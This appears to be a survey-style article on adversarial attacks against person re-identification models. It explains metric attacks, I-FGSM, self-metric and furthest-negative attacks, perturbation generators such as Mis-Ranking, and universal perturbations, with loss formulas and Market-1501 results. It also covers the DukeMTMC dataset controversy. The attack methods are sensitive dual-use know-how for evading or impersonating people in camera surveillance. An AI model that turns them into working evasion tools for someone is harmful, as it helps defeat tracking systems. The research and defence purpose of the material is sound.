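# Adversarial attacks on person re-identification models

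## How re-identification works and what an attack must change

Person re-identification (re-ID) means finding pictures of the same person across cameras whose views do not overlap. An operator starts with one picture of a pedestrian, and software searches the other cameras' footage for the same person. The pictures are small (128 by 64 pixels in one standard collection), so matching depends more on clothing, build and colour than on the face. Zheng, Yang and Hauptmann (2016), in *Person Re-identification*, trace the term to a 2005 paper on tracking people through several cameras, and say re-ID became a separate field in 2006. Researchers began using neural networks for re-ID in 2014, and these soon outperformed hand-designed measurements of colour and texture on most of the standard tests.

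An adversarial attack is a change to a picture, often too slight for a person to notice, computed to completely alter a neural network's output. In re-ID, the model then fails to match a person with their own pictures, or matches them with somebody else. Bai, Li and colleagues (2019) describe *Adversarial Metric Attack and Defense for Person Re-identification* as the first systematic study of the problem. They had two kinds of user in mind: criminals who want to disappear from a database, and people with sensitive identities who need protection from tracking.

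### From camera to ranked list

A working system has three tasks. First, a detector, a separate network that looks for human figures, draws a box around each person in a video frame, and the system crops out each box. These crops are often poor because the detector may cut off the feet, include a lot of background, or box something that isn't a person.

The re-ID network then turns each crop into an embedding, a list of numbers that gives the picture's position in a space. The main model in *In Defense of the Triplet Loss for Person Re-Identification* (Hermans, Beyer and Leibe, 2017) uses 128 numbers. Training arranges the space so that pictures of the same person lie close together, apart from pictures of other people.

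In the last step, the system searches the stored pictures, called the gallery, for matches to the operator's picture, called the query. It measures the distance from the query's embedding to every embedding in the gallery and lists the gallery pictures, nearest first. The model only computes the embeddings and does not name anyone.

### Training, and the part that engineers throw away

Training requires crops labeled by person and usually combines two objectives. Luo, Gu and colleagues (2019) used this approach in *Bag of Tricks and A Strong Baseline for Deep Person Re-identification*, training ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on batches of 16 people with four pictures each.

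One training objective is to identify the person in each image. A classifier takes the image's embedding and outputs a probability for each person in the training set. The identity loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the classifier gives to the correct person. The loss approaches zero as *p* approaches one.

The triplet loss works directly on distances. It takes an anchor picture *a*, a positive *p* of the same person, and a negative *n* of someone else.

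$$L_{\text{triplet}} = \max\bigl(0,\; m + D(a,p) - D(a,n)\bigr)$$

*D* is the distance between two embeddings and *m* is a margin, which Luo and colleagues set to 0.3. The loss is zero when the negative is at least *m* further from the anchor than the positive is. If the positive is 0.3 away and the negative 0.5, the loss is 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.1, and training pulls the positive closer to the anchor and pushes the negative away. Luo and colleagues point out that distances of 1.3 and 1.5 also give a loss of 0.1. Because the triplet loss depends only on the difference between the two distances, it does not fix how tight a person's cluster must be.

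How well the network learns depends heavily on which triplets it trains on. After a while, it learns almost nothing from comparing two people in differently coloured clothes, but it still learns a good deal from comparing two people who look alike. For each picture in a batch, Hermans and colleagues selected the most distant picture of the same person and the nearest picture of anyone else. They avoided searching the whole dataset for the hardest cases because that mostly turns up outliers.

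When training ends, engineers discard the classifier and keep the network that computes embeddings. They have no use for the classifier, because the people whom an operator will search for were not in the training set. On Market-1501, a standard benchmark, models train on 750 people and face 751 different ones in the test, and a classifier with 750 outputs has no output for any of the 751. (The classifier takes part of the model's learned resistance to attack with it, as Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Debiased Dual-Invariant Defense for Adversarially Robust Person Re-Identification*.)

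### A worked example with angles

Many systems scale every embedding to length one, so only its direction matters. The squared Euclidean distance between two such embeddings is 2(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between them, so ranking by distance or by angle gives the same list.

Suppose, for example, that embeddings are two-dimensional and the gallery has two images. The query points to 0 degrees, the true match to 20 and a stranger to 60. The true match ranks first because it is 20 degrees from the query (cosine 0.94), while the stranger is 60 degrees away (cosine 0.50). An attacker then alters the query image so that its embedding turns to 50 degrees. The true match is now 30 degrees away and the stranger only 10, so the stranger ranks first, although neither gallery image has changed. The order flips at 40 degrees, halfway between the two gallery embeddings.

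The direction of the move matters as much as its size. If the attacker had turned the query to −50 degrees, the true match would be 70 degrees away, much further than before, but it would still rank first because the stranger would be 110 degrees away. Moving a query away from the same person's pictures spoils the ranking only if someone else's picture ends up closer. A real gallery holds thousands of pictures, which gives the attacker many more strangers to move the query towards.

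Some systems check people against a watch-list instead of ranking the gallery. *Adversarial Open-World Person Re-Identification* (Li, Wu and Zheng, 2018) describes this setting, in which the gallery holds a few wanted people, most passers-by are not in it, and the system reports a match only when the distance falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 30 degrees, the query at −50 matches nobody, so the attack succeeds. Most re-ID researchers instead assume that the person in the query appears in the gallery, and they score the ranking.

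Attacks can greatly change the similarity scores that real models compute. In an example from Bai and colleagues, changes too faint to see in two gallery pictures cut the query's similarity to the true match from 0.829 to 0.105 and raised its similarity to a different person from 0.120 to 0.803.

### Rank-1 and average precision

Studies of attacks use two scores to measure a ranking, rank-1 and mean average precision (mAP). Rank-1 is the share of queries whose closest gallery picture shows the right person. It depends only on the top result, which is a drawback when the gallery holds many pictures of the same person. In Market-1501, each query has an average of 14.8 correct matches from other cameras. Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2015), who introduced that benchmark in *Scalable Person Re-identification*, therefore added mAP.

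For each correct picture in the ranked list, we calculate the share of pictures up to and including that rank that are correct. The query's average precision is the mean of these shares. Suppose a query has two correct pictures in the gallery, at ranks 1 and 4. The shares are 1/1 and 2/4, so the average precision is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. If the same two pictures are at ranks 5 and 10, the shares are 1/5 and 2/10, and the average precision is 0.2. The mean over all queries is the mAP, usually given as a percentage.

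Papers on attacks often report the mAP drop rate, which is the fall in mAP divided by the mAP without an attack. If an attack affected every query as in the example, mAP would fall from 75% to 20%, a drop rate of 73%.

Rank-1 can overstate an attack's success. If an attack pushes the two correct pictures from ranks 1 and 2 to ranks 2 and 3, the query scores zero on rank-1, but its average precision is still 0.58, and an operator who looks through the first ten pictures will find the person at once. A fall in mAP of close to 100% is much stronger evidence that the person has disappeared from the list.

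### Detectors, classifiers and a confusion of names

Many adversarial clothing attacks target the detector, which runs before the re-ID model. Wang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *AdvTiles*, designed a camouflage pattern for a T-shirt and trousers by minimising the detector's confidence in the box around the wearer, and report an average success rate of 86.2% over a range of detectors. When such an attack works, the re-ID model gets no crop of the person to compare. An attack on re-ID still lets the detector find the person, but shifts the embedding that the re-ID model computes from the crop. Only this second kind of attack can help someone pass as another person, since a person whom the detector misses cannot match anybody.

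Attacks on re-ID are related to earlier attacks on image classifiers. A classifier has a fixed list of labels, and the attacker alters a picture so that it crosses the border between two of them. Bai and colleagues explain that this often fails against re-ID because the search uses only distances, and the borders belong to a classifier that is discarded after training. Suppose the query is at 0 degrees, its true match is at 20, and the classifier's border is at 10. An attack that moves the query to 12 degrees changes its label, but the query is now only 8 degrees from its true match, closer than before the attack.

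Bai and colleagues therefore drop the training loss and attack the distance itself, which they call a metric attack. Write *f* for the network, *x* for the picture under attack, *δ* for the change to it and *y* for another picture of the same person. The attacker looks for

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\bigl(f(x+\delta),\, f(y)\bigr) \quad \text{with every entry of } \delta \text{ between } -\epsilon \text{ and } \epsilon$$

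The limit ε is called the perturbation budget. A common value is 8/255, which lets each colour value of each pixel change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. To make the picture match a chosen stranger, the attacker replaces *y* with the stranger's picture and minimises the distance instead.

An attack on an unknown re-ID system faces more unknowns than an attack on an unknown classifier. Bian, Liu and colleagues (2024) observe in *Learning to Learn Transferable Generative Attack for Person Re-Identification* that tests on classifiers usually let the attacker use the same training data as the target. In re-ID, the people in the query are new, the cameras may be new too, and the target may have learned its embedding space from a different dataset.

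In many re-ID paper titles, "adversarial" has a second meaning, which comes from generative adversarial networks. In these, one network produces artificial pictures while another learns to tell them from real ones, and both improve by competing. Li, Wu and Zheng used such a network to produce imposters that resemble the people on a watch-list, and trained their re-ID model to reject them. They call this attack and defence, but it all happens during training and doesn't show how well the finished model would withstand a picture altered by an outsider. Some papers use both senses. Zhou and colleagues, for example, train a model on attacked pictures while setting it against a second network that tries to tell the embeddings of attacked pictures from those of clean ones.

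### The choices that define an attack

A success rate means little without knowing the attacker's goal and resources. In *evasion*, the person no longer matches their own pictures, and in *impersonation*, they match a particular other person. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) uses these terms for what other papers call untargeted and targeted attacks. Impersonation is the narrower goal because it requires a match with a specific stranger, whereas in the example with angles, a match with any stranger would be enough for evasion.

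In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model's parameters and can compute exactly how each pixel affects the embedding. A black-box attacker doesn't have the parameters, so they usually build the attack on a surrogate, a re-ID model of their own, and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target.

An attack may be digital or worn. Digital attacks change pixel values after the camera has taken the picture, so the attacker must have access to the file or the video stream. A worn attack, such as the printed clothing pattern advPattern, needs no such access, but it has to work despite folds and changes in light and distance, and it cannot keep changes in pixel values within a limit of 8/255.

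Most attacks happen at test time and leave the model unchanged. In others, the attacker adds altered pictures to the training data to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a certain trigger in a picture later activates. The attacker then needs access to the data long before the search, but may need very little access afterwards.

Finally, attacks differ in which picture they alter. Bian and colleagues alter the query. Bai and colleagues instead alter the gallery, using the query as their reference point, which assumes that the attacker knows in advance which picture the operator will search with. The two approaches have much the same effect on a single pair of pictures, but across a whole system an altered query spoils one search, whereas an altered gallery picture can go missing from every search that should find it.

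Clothing may alter both the query and the true match, which can defeat the attack. If a jacket turned the query's embedding from 0 to 100 degrees and the true match's from 20 to 120, the two would still be 20 degrees apart, while the stranger at 60 would be 40 degrees from the query. A garment that shifts all pictures of its wearer in the same way leaves them as easy to match with each other as before. It has to produce different embeddings in different cameras or push the wearer's embeddings towards someone else's.

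### The benchmarks

Three pedestrian image datasets recur throughout this literature. *Deep Learning for Person Re-identification* (Ye, Shen et al., 2020) lists their sizes and the best rank-1 scores at the time of the survey.

| Dataset | Year | People | Pictures | Cameras | Best rank-1 in the 2020 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market-1501 | 2015 | 1,501 | 32,668 | 6 | 96.2% |
| DukeMTMC-reID | 2017 | 1,404 | 36,411 | 8 | 91.6% |
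| MSMT17 | 2018 | 4,101 | 126,441 | 15 | 82.3% |

The pictures in Market-1501 come from six cameras in front of a campus supermarket. Their views partly overlap, although re-ID is defined for cameras whose views do not. A detector cropped the gallery images, so they include its errors, while people drew the boxes for the 3,368 queries by hand. Scoring excludes correct matches from the query's own camera because they would be too easy. By 2020 the best models had passed the human rank-1 score of 93.5%, so an attack on Market-1501 starts from a model that makes few mistakes.

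The pictures in DukeMTMC-reID come from video that eight cameras recorded on the campus of Duke University in March 2014, as about 2,000 students walked between classes. Duke took the parent dataset's website down on 25 April 2019, after press reports had led its ethics board to investigate. According to The Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students' faces* (2019), the board had approved a study in a "defined indoor space" with data available only on request, but the researchers filmed outdoors and put the data on a public website. Carlo Tomasi, one of the researchers, admitted both departures and apologised in a letter to the newspaper, *Video analysis research at Duke* (2019). He said that posters at every entrance to the area had told people how to have their data erased, and that nobody had asked. By then companies and military academies had worked with the footage.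 Harvey's *Duke MTMC Dataset* (2021) lists, among others, the Chinese surveillance firms Hikvision and SenseTime and a project supported by the US Department of Homeland Security.

Researchers kept using the dataset after its withdrawal. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, sampled about a fifth of the papers that cite DukeMTMC or its offshoots and found 73 uses in papers from 2020, the year after the takedown. Most of these uses were of offshoots such as DukeMTMC-reID, copies of which remained online. Researchers studying attacks have used it too, with Zhou and colleagues reporting results on it as recently as 2025.

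MSMT17 is the largest and hardest of the three. The best mAP on it in the 2020 survey was 60.8%, compared with more than 91% on Market-1501, so many correct images ranked far down the list even without an attack.

High scores on any of these depend on training and testing with the same cameras. Luo and colleagues' model reached 86.4% rank-1 on DukeMTMC-reID after training on that dataset, but 27.5% after training on Market-1501. Without the training trick of blanking random parts of the pictures, the second score rose to 41.4%, still less than half the first. A low score on unfamiliar cameras therefore doesn't show that an attack succeeded unless the score without the attack is also reported.

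## Digital attacks with full access to the model

White-box tests measure how badly a model can fail within a given perturbation budget when the attacker knows its parameters.

### Computing the attack

During training, engineers hold the pictures fixed and adjust the network. An attacker holds the network fixed and adjusts one picture. For evasion, Bai and colleagues try to increase the squared Euclidean distance *D* between the embedding of a picture *x* and that of another picture of the same person, *y*. They start from the clean picture and repeat one step:

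$$x_{n+1} = \operatorname{clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Bigl(x_n + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla_{x_n} D(f(x_n),\, f(y))\bigr)\Bigr)$$

The gradient ∇*D* contains one slope for each colour value of each pixel, which is the change in distance if that value rises by one brightness level. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so the attacker raises every value with a positive slope by the step size α and lowers every value with a negative slope by the same amount. The clip function then pulls back any value more than ε from its original or outside the range from 0 to 255.

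Each slope is tiny, but a picture of 128 by 64 pixels has 24,576 colour values. If every slope were 0.00001 in size, changing each value by one level in the right direction would raise the squared distance by about 0.25, where the maximum is 4 for embeddings of length one. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically changing the squared distance by about 0.0016. A computed perturbation can therefore ruin a search even when the same amount of camera noise would hardly affect the results.

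Suppose the budget is five levels, the step size is one, and the attack has reached its sixth step. The table shows what that step does to four colour values.

| Original value | Before the step | Slope | After the signed step | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 125 | +0.00003 | 126 | 125 |
| 64 | 61 | −0.00001 | 60 | 60 |
| 200 | 197 | +0.000002 | 198 | 198 |
| 253 | 255 | +0.00002 | 256 | 255 |

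The value that began at 120 has already changed by the maximum allowed, so it stays at 125. The one that began at 253 can't go above 255. The value that began at 200 had been falling, but its slope is now positive, so it rises by a full level, even though that slope is the smallest of the four. The attacker then runs the altered picture through the network again to get new slopes.

Bai and colleagues adapted this procedure from attacks on classifiers. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size ε, using slopes measured at the clean picture. Those slopes may be wrong once pixel values have changed by a few levels. The iterative version, I-FGSM, takes small steps and measures the slopes again before each one. To impersonate a stranger, the attacker uses that person's picture as *y* and subtracts the signed step instead of adding it.

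### Results on four models

Bai and colleagues trained three networks (ResNet-50, ResNeXt-50 and DenseNet-121) with the identity loss, and a second ResNet-50 with the triplet loss. For each person in the query set, they altered that person's gallery pictures, with a budget of 5/255, a step size of one level and about six steps. These are the mAP scores on Market-1501, in percent:

| Model | No attack | FGSM | I-FGSM |
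|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, identity loss | 77.52 | 7.05 | 0.37 |
| ResNeXt-50, identity loss | 78.21 | 10.47 | 0.46 |
| DenseNet-121, identity loss | 79.08 | 9.18 | 0.52 |
| ResNet-50, triplet loss | 67.86 | 4.32 | 0.21 |

The iterative attack, which takes several small steps, did far more damage than the attack that takes one large step. I estimate that randomly shuffling the Market-1501 gallery would give an mAP between 0.1% and 0.2%, so the iterative attack left little useful order in the ranked lists.

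The model trained with the triplet loss did worst, so training on distances did not protect it against an attack that also targets them. On DukeMTMC-reID, I-FGSM cut the first ResNet-50's score from 67.72% to 0.18%.

Bai and colleagues also used I-FGSM to attack the classifier's output, as attacks on image classifiers do. The first ResNet-50's mAP was 52.93% under this attack, compared with 0.37% under the metric attack. Both attacks had the same budget, so the difference comes from the choice of objective.

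A version of I-FGSM with momentum adds up the gradients from earlier steps so that the direction changes less from step to step. It did slightly less damage than plain I-FGSM on all four models, although it transfers better to other models.

The evidence on impersonation is more limited. Bai and colleagues illustrate it with ranked lists. In one, a search for a woman returned altered pictures of men near the top. Such examples prove that impersonation is possible, but judging how reliable it is would require a success rate over many pairs of people.

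### Pushing a picture away from itself

I-FGSM needs a second picture of the person. *Vulnerability of Person Re-identification Models to Metric Adversarial Attacks* (Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch, 2020) removed this requirement with the self-metric attack. The attacker adds random noise to a copy of the picture, then pushes the embeddings of the copy and the original apart (Gong, Huang and Chen, 2021, *Person Re-identification Method Based on Color Attack and Joint Defence*).

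Without the noise, the attack would never start. The distance between a picture and itself is zero, the lowest possible value, so every slope is zero and the signed step changes nothing. Suppose an embedding has only one number, *z*, which starts at *z*₀. The squared distance is (*z* − *z*₀)², and its slope, 2(*z* − *z*₀), is zero at the start. If noise moves *z* by 0.01, the slope becomes 0.02. The sign function keeps only whether the slope is positive or negative, so even this small slope lets the attacker take a full first step.

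Gong and colleagues tested the attack on queries from Market-1501, with a budget of 5/255 and 15 steps. It cut their baseline model's mAP from 72.1% to 11.1% and its rank-1 from 88.4% to 15.7%. I-FGSM, which used other pictures of the person, cut the same model's scores to 4.3% and 8.1%.

Gong and colleagues noticed that searches with attacked queries returned people in the wrong colours, and designed a variant to exploit this. At each step, the attacker turns a random rectangle of the clean picture grey and pushes the attacked picture's embedding away from that of the partly grey one. This lowered mAP to 9.6%, which they attribute to the attack on colour. But when they used one partly grey picture throughout, mAP was 11.0%, almost the same as under the ordinary self-metric attack. Most of the small gain therefore seems to come from changing the reference picture at every step.

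### Turning the embedding around

An earlier attack also needs only the query. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2018), in *Open Set Adversarial Examples*, proposed the opposite-direction feature attack, which tries to turn the query's embedding by 180 degrees. The attacker scales the embeddings of the clean picture *x* and the attacked picture *x′* to length one and minimises the squared length of their sum:

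$$J(x') = \left\lVert \frac{f(x')}{\lVert f(x') \rVert} + \frac{f(x)}{\lVert f(x) \rVert} \right\rVert^2$$

The sum is zero when the two embeddings point in opposite directions. A true match that was very similar to the clean query is then very dissimilar to the attacked query.

For embeddings of length one, this objective is equivalent to that of the self-metric attack, because the squared distances to the original and to its opposite add up to 4, so increasing one reduces the other. The two attacks differ in how they begin. Zheng and colleagues give a gradient of −4 times the scaled embedding at the clean picture, which would let the attack start without noise. But their formula leaves out the derivative of the scaling. With that included, the gradient at the clean picture is zero, so a program that computes the exact gradient needs a random start, as in the self-metric attack.

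An attack on a standard ResNet-50 cannot reverse the direction of an embedding. The model's final layer outputs no negative numbers, so two embeddings are never more than 90 degrees apart. This limit doesn't protect the model, because a true match at 90 degrees from the query would still come last in the ranking.

Zheng and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 that scored 88.56% rank-1 and 70.28% mAP on clean Market-1501 queries. They compared their attack with three attacks on the classifier's output, using steps of one level for the iterative methods. The table gives rank-1 and mAP in percent. For the classifier attacks, it gives the lowest score that any of the three reached.

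| Budget | Strongest classifier attack (rank-1 / mAP) | Opposite-direction attack (rank-1 / mAP) |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 81.06 / 61.76 | 82.54 / 63.93 |
| 4/255 | 61.19 / 43.02 | 53.59 / 38.24 |
| 8/255 | 28.12 / 17.93 | 11.02 / 7.84 |
| 12/255 | 11.73 / 6.83 | 2.64 / 2.03 |
| 16/255 | 4.87 / 3.09 | 0.68 / 0.72 |

Attacks on the classifier also spoil the ranking, because changing the classifier's output shifts the embedding it is computed from. At budgets of 4/255 and above, they spoil it less than the opposite-direction attack does, and the gap in percentage points is widest at 8/255. At 16/255, the strongest of them left a correct picture among the first ten results for 14.31% of queries, against 2.88% for the opposite-direction attack. The order reversed at small budgets on Cifar-10, which tests ordinary image classification, the task whose output the classifier attacks target. At 4/255,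 the opposite-direction attack left 27.58% of the labels correct, against 4.98% for an iterative classifier attack.

The opposite-direction attack was much weaker against a 2018 model that describes a person's body part by part. Even at 16/255, it cut rank-1 from 92.70% to 34.00% and mAP from 77.14% to 21.52%. A one-step classifier attack did almost as well, cutting rank-1 to 37.11%. With full access, many small steps on the right objective should clearly beat a single large one, so the attack had probably not found the most damaging image within the budget. The 34% is therefore better treated as an upper limit on the model's resistance, since a stronger attack might push it much lower.

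Zheng, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested the method on five image-retrieval datasets in the journal version, *U-Turn*, and again found it more successful than attacks on the classifier. They also extended the method to systems that process a query at several sizes.

### Pulling towards the furthest person

A push has no destination. As the example with angles showed, a query can move a long way from its true match and still rank it first if no stranger is nearer. Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch addressed this with a second method, the furthest-negative attack, which gives the query somewhere to go. The attacker looks through a set of labelled pictures, finds the person whose embeddings are furthest from the query's, and maximises

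$$L = \sum_{p} D\bigl(f(x'), f(p)\bigr) - \sum_{n} D\bigl(f(x'), f(n)\bigr)$$

where *p* runs over other pictures of the same person and *n* over pictures of the furthest one. Zhou and colleagues give this formula with a random start and the same signed, clipped steps as I-FGSM. It reverses the aim of the triplet loss.

Pulling the query toward the furthest person rather than the nearest puts more strangers ahead of the true matches. Suppose the query is at 0 degrees, its two true matches are at 15 and 20, and three strangers are at 60, 110 and 170. If the attacker pulls the query to the nearest stranger, at 60, the true matches are 45 and 40 degrees away and rank second and third, so the average precision is still 0.58. If the attacker pulls it to 170 instead, all three strangers rank ahead of the true matches, and the average precision falls to 0.33. Pulling the query toward the furthest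 person also helps push it away from its true matches, because that person's pictures lie far from the query's original position.

This is still evasion because the attacker doesn't choose whom the query will resemble, and the attack succeeds whether or not the query reaches the furthest person's pictures.

Zhou and colleagues compare the three attacks on undefended models, altering the queries with a budget of 8/255 and 16 steps. The ResNet-50 results on Market-1501 and DukeMTMC-reID come from a 2024 adversarial training paper by Wei, Pan and colleagues. Each cell gives mAP and rank-1 in percent.

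| Model and dataset | No attack | I-FGSM | Self-metric | Furthest-negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Market-1501 | 78.49 / 92.01 | 1.25 / 1.95 | 0.27 / 0.26 | 0.20 / 0.17 |
| ResNet-50, DukeMTMC-reID | 68.83 / 83.80 | 0.89 / 1.17 | 0.30 / 0.18 | 0.10 / 0.00 |
| ResNet-50, MSMT17 | 48.10 / 76.63 | 1.14 / 1.76 | 0.22 / 0.22 | 0.13 / 0.22 |
| ResNet-101, Market-1501 | 86.06 / 94.57 | 0.65 / 0.80 | 0.70 / 0.77 | 0.23 / 0.24 |
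| APNet, Market-1501 | 78.52 / 92.10 | 2.30 / 2.93 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.72 / 0.68 |

On Market-1501, the furthest-negative attack left the ResNet-50 with a correct first result for about six of the 3,368 queries. The mAP drop rate was 99.7%. Raising the budget to 10/255 made little difference because accuracy was already close to zero. The attack also worked against ResNet-101, a deeper network, and APNet, which is built around attention to different parts of the image.

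Zhou and colleagues report 14 such combinations of network, training data and test data. The furthest-negative attack produced the lowest mAP in all but one, an APNet trained on Market-1501 and tested on DukeMTMC-reID. The self-metric attack did more damage than I-FGSM in seven combinations and less in the other seven. It did much less in Gong and colleagues' test, but that test used a different model, budget and number of steps from those in the table, and nobody has varied these one at a time to find the cause of the difference.

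The order of the three attacks hardly matters on undefended models, since a system with an mAP of either 0.2% or 1.25% would be unusable. It matters more on defended models, where the attacks give clearly different scores and testing with only the weakest would make the defence look stronger than it is.

### What the attacker must have

The attacker needs to know how the system compares embeddings as well as the model's parameters. Bai and colleagues tested a learned distance that accounts for correlations between the numbers in an embedding. An attack computed with Euclidean distance did less damage when the gallery was ranked with the learned distance than when it was ranked with Euclidean distance. The attack was also weaker when the two distances were swapped.

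Many systems also re-sort the list at the end by checking which pictures are among each other's nearest neighbours. In Gong and colleagues' test, this step raised the mAP under I-FGSM from 4.3% to 13.0%. Combining models also makes the attack harder. When Bai and colleagues attacked three networks at once by averaging their distances, I-FGSM left an mAP of about 4% on Market-1501, roughly ten times the score for a single network. None of these changes restored accurate search, but they show that the near-zero scores depend on an exact match between the attacker's calculation and the system's.

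The attacks also differ in the pictures they require. The self-metric and opposite-direction attacks use only the query. I-FGSM needs another picture of the same person, and the furthest-negative attack also needs labelled pictures of other people. Zhou and colleagues take these extra pictures from the query set, which in Market-1501 holds four or five pictures of each person, taken by the same cameras as the gallery pictures. People who want to hide would rarely have footage from the operator's cameras, though they have plenty of other photographs of themselves.

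The hardest condition to meet outside a laboratory is access to the pixels after capture. An attack on the gallery requires write access to the operator's database, and someone with that access could delete the pictures instead, although the operator might notice the gap. An attack on the query is more plausible if the attacker supplies the picture, for instance by posting an altered photograph that an operator later uses for a search. Zheng and colleagues chose queries for a different reason, to reduce computation. A gallery may hold millions of pictures, each needing its own perturbation, and a 16-step attack runs the network forwards and backwards 16 times for every picture.

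## Universal perturbations and networks that generate attacks

An attacker can do nearly all of this computation in advance by training either a universal perturbation or a generator. A universal perturbation is a single pattern of small pixel changes that the attacker adds to every picture. A generator is a neural network that outputs a perturbation for a given picture in one pass. Both methods need a re-ID model and a collection of pedestrian pictures for training. After training, the attacker can hide a new person without running the re-ID model again or having other pictures of that person.

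To train a universal perturbation, the attacker takes signed steps, as in I-FGSM, but adds up the slopes from many pictures before each step. Suppose that raising one colour value by a level would change the distance to the person's other pictures by +0.00003 for one query, +0.00001 for another and −0.00002 for a third. The sum is positive, so the attacker raises that value in the perturbation, even though this moves the third query slightly closer to its true matches. A universal perturbation should therefore do less damage to any one picture than a perturbation computed for that picture alone. The difference depends on how often the slopes have the same sign across pictures.

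Researchers usually test these attacks by altering the queries and leaving the gallery clean. This matters a great deal for a universal perturbation, because adding the same pattern to a query and its true match might shift the features of both images in the same way, so the two might still match.

### Mis-Ranking

Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Transferable, Controllable, and Inconspicuous Adversarial Attacks on Person Re-identification With Deep Mis-Ranking* (2020), trained a generator to turn the ranking upside down. Write *x′* for the altered picture, *p* for other pictures of the same person in the training batch, *n* for pictures of other people, *D* for the squared distance and Δ for a margin. The generator learns to reduce

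$$L = \max\Bigl(0,\; \Delta + \max_{n} D\bigl(f(x'), f(n)\bigr) - \min_{p} D\bigl(f(x'), f(p)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

This loss compares the furthest stranger with the nearest picture of the same person. Suppose the true matches are at squared distances of 0.3 and 0.5, the strangers are at 0.9 and 1.2, and the margin is 0.3. The loss is 0.3 + 1.2 − 0.3 = 1.2. It reaches zero only when the furthest stranger is closer than the nearest true match by at least 0.3, which means every stranger in the batch ranks ahead of every true match.

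The generator also learns from a misclassification loss, which pushes the altered picture towards the person whom the classifier considers least likely, and gives a little weight to all the other wrong people too. Wang and colleagues tested the losses separately on AlignedReID, a model that aligns body parts before comparing them. These are the Market-1501 scores in percent, with a budget of 16/255:

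| What the generator learned from | Rank-1 | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 91.8 | 79.1 |
| Standard misclassification loss | 28.5 | 23.8 |
| Their misclassification loss | 13.7 | 12.5 |
| Mis-ranking loss | 4.5 | 5.1 |
| Mis-ranking and their misclassification loss | 1.4 | 2.3 |

An objective that targets distances did more damage than one that targets labels, as it did in the attacks computed separately for each image. With both losses, the attack reduced rank-1 scores to between 0.9% and 5.0% on ten models trained on Market-1501. The highest score was for PCB, which describes a person in six separate parts.

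Wang and colleagues report that their generator beat projected gradient descent (PGD), an iterative attack much like I-FGSM. PGD left AlignedReID with a rank-1 of 10.2%. PGD probably had a weaker objective, because an attack that works on each picture separately should beat a generator when both have full access and the same objective. The opposite-direction attack gives a better idea of how much weaker the faster generator is. At 16/255 it reduced a ResNet-50's mAP to 0.72%, while Mis-Ranking reduced the mAP of an initially somewhat less accurate ResNet-50 to 4.4%.

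To keep the changes hard to see, the generator trains against a discriminator, a network that learns to tell altered pictures from clean ones. The discriminator combines the results of three sub-networks, which process the picture at full size, a quarter of its area and a sixteenth of its area. A further loss term penalises changes in brightness, contrast and local structure. When Wang and colleagues replaced this discriminator with a commonly used one, rank-1 under attack rose from 24.4% to 53.3% at a budget of 10/255, and from 0.0% to 48.3% at 40/255. Such a large effect is surprising, because a discriminator that is harder to fool should restrict the generator more. Wang and colleagues attribute it to the three scales capturing more detail, which the attack can use.

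The attacker can also decide how many pixels to change. The discriminator's output gives each pixel a score, and a sampler keeps the noise at the highest-scoring pixels and sets it to zero elsewhere. This hard cut-off has no useful gradient, since a small change in a score usually leaves the selection unchanged. Training therefore uses the hard selection to build the image and smooth probabilities to compute the gradients. The table gives AlignedReID's rank-1 accuracy in percent. Wang and colleagues allowed larger changes per pixel for the results in the last column.

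| Share of pixels changed | Budget of 16/255 | Larger changes |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.4 | |
| 1/2 | 39.3 | |
| 1/4 | 72.7 | 0.3 |
| 1/8 | | 0.6 |
| 1/16 | | 8.2 |
| 1/32 | | 59.4 |
| 1/64 | | 75.5 |

An attack that changes fewer pixels works only if it changes each one more, which makes the changes more noticeable. When limited to an eighth of the pixels, the sampler mostly selected those in the upper half of the image, where the person's upper body is.

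At 40/255, uniform random noise cut rank-1 to 51.1% at random places and to 50.7% at the places the sampler had chosen, while the generator's own noise cut it to 39.7%. The choice of place clearly contributed little, although Wang and colleagues conclude that the sampler finds sensitive places, and Gaussian noise did do slightly more damage there (79.4% instead of 81.9%). Because random noise alone can do much of the damage at a budget this large, evidence from smaller budgets, at which it does almost nothing, is more convincing. Mis-Ranking is weaker at smaller budgets, cutting rank-1 to 1.4% at 16/255 but only to 24.4% at 10/255.

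*Look Closer to Your Enemy* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2022) improved on these scores with a generator that kept most of Mis-Ranking's design and added a memory. The memory has one entry for each person in the training set, learned from the target model's internal features. The generator looks up another person's entry and alters the picture to bring its features closer to that entry. At 16/255, this lowered AlignedReID's rank-1 to 0.1%. TransReID, which uses a transformer where most re-ID models use convolutional networks, fell from 95.1% to 0.9%, compared with 5.2% under Mis-Ranking. Mis-Ranking was stronger against HACNN, a model built around attention, lowering its rank-1 to 0.9%, compared with 2.8% under the newer attack.

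### One pattern for the whole ranked list

In *Beyond Universal Person Re-ID Attack*, Ding, Wei and colleagues (2019) trained a single pattern on 800 images without a generator, limiting the change to each pixel value to 10/255. They called it MUAP ("more universal adversarial perturbation") because they wanted it to work on other models as well as other images.

The mis-ranking loss uses one image of a different person and one true match at a time. Ding and colleagues instead lower the average precision, which depends on the whole ranked list. This is difficult because ranks are whole numbers. If an image moves slightly further from the query, it usually keeps its rank, so the average precision stays the same and the attacker has no gradient to follow.

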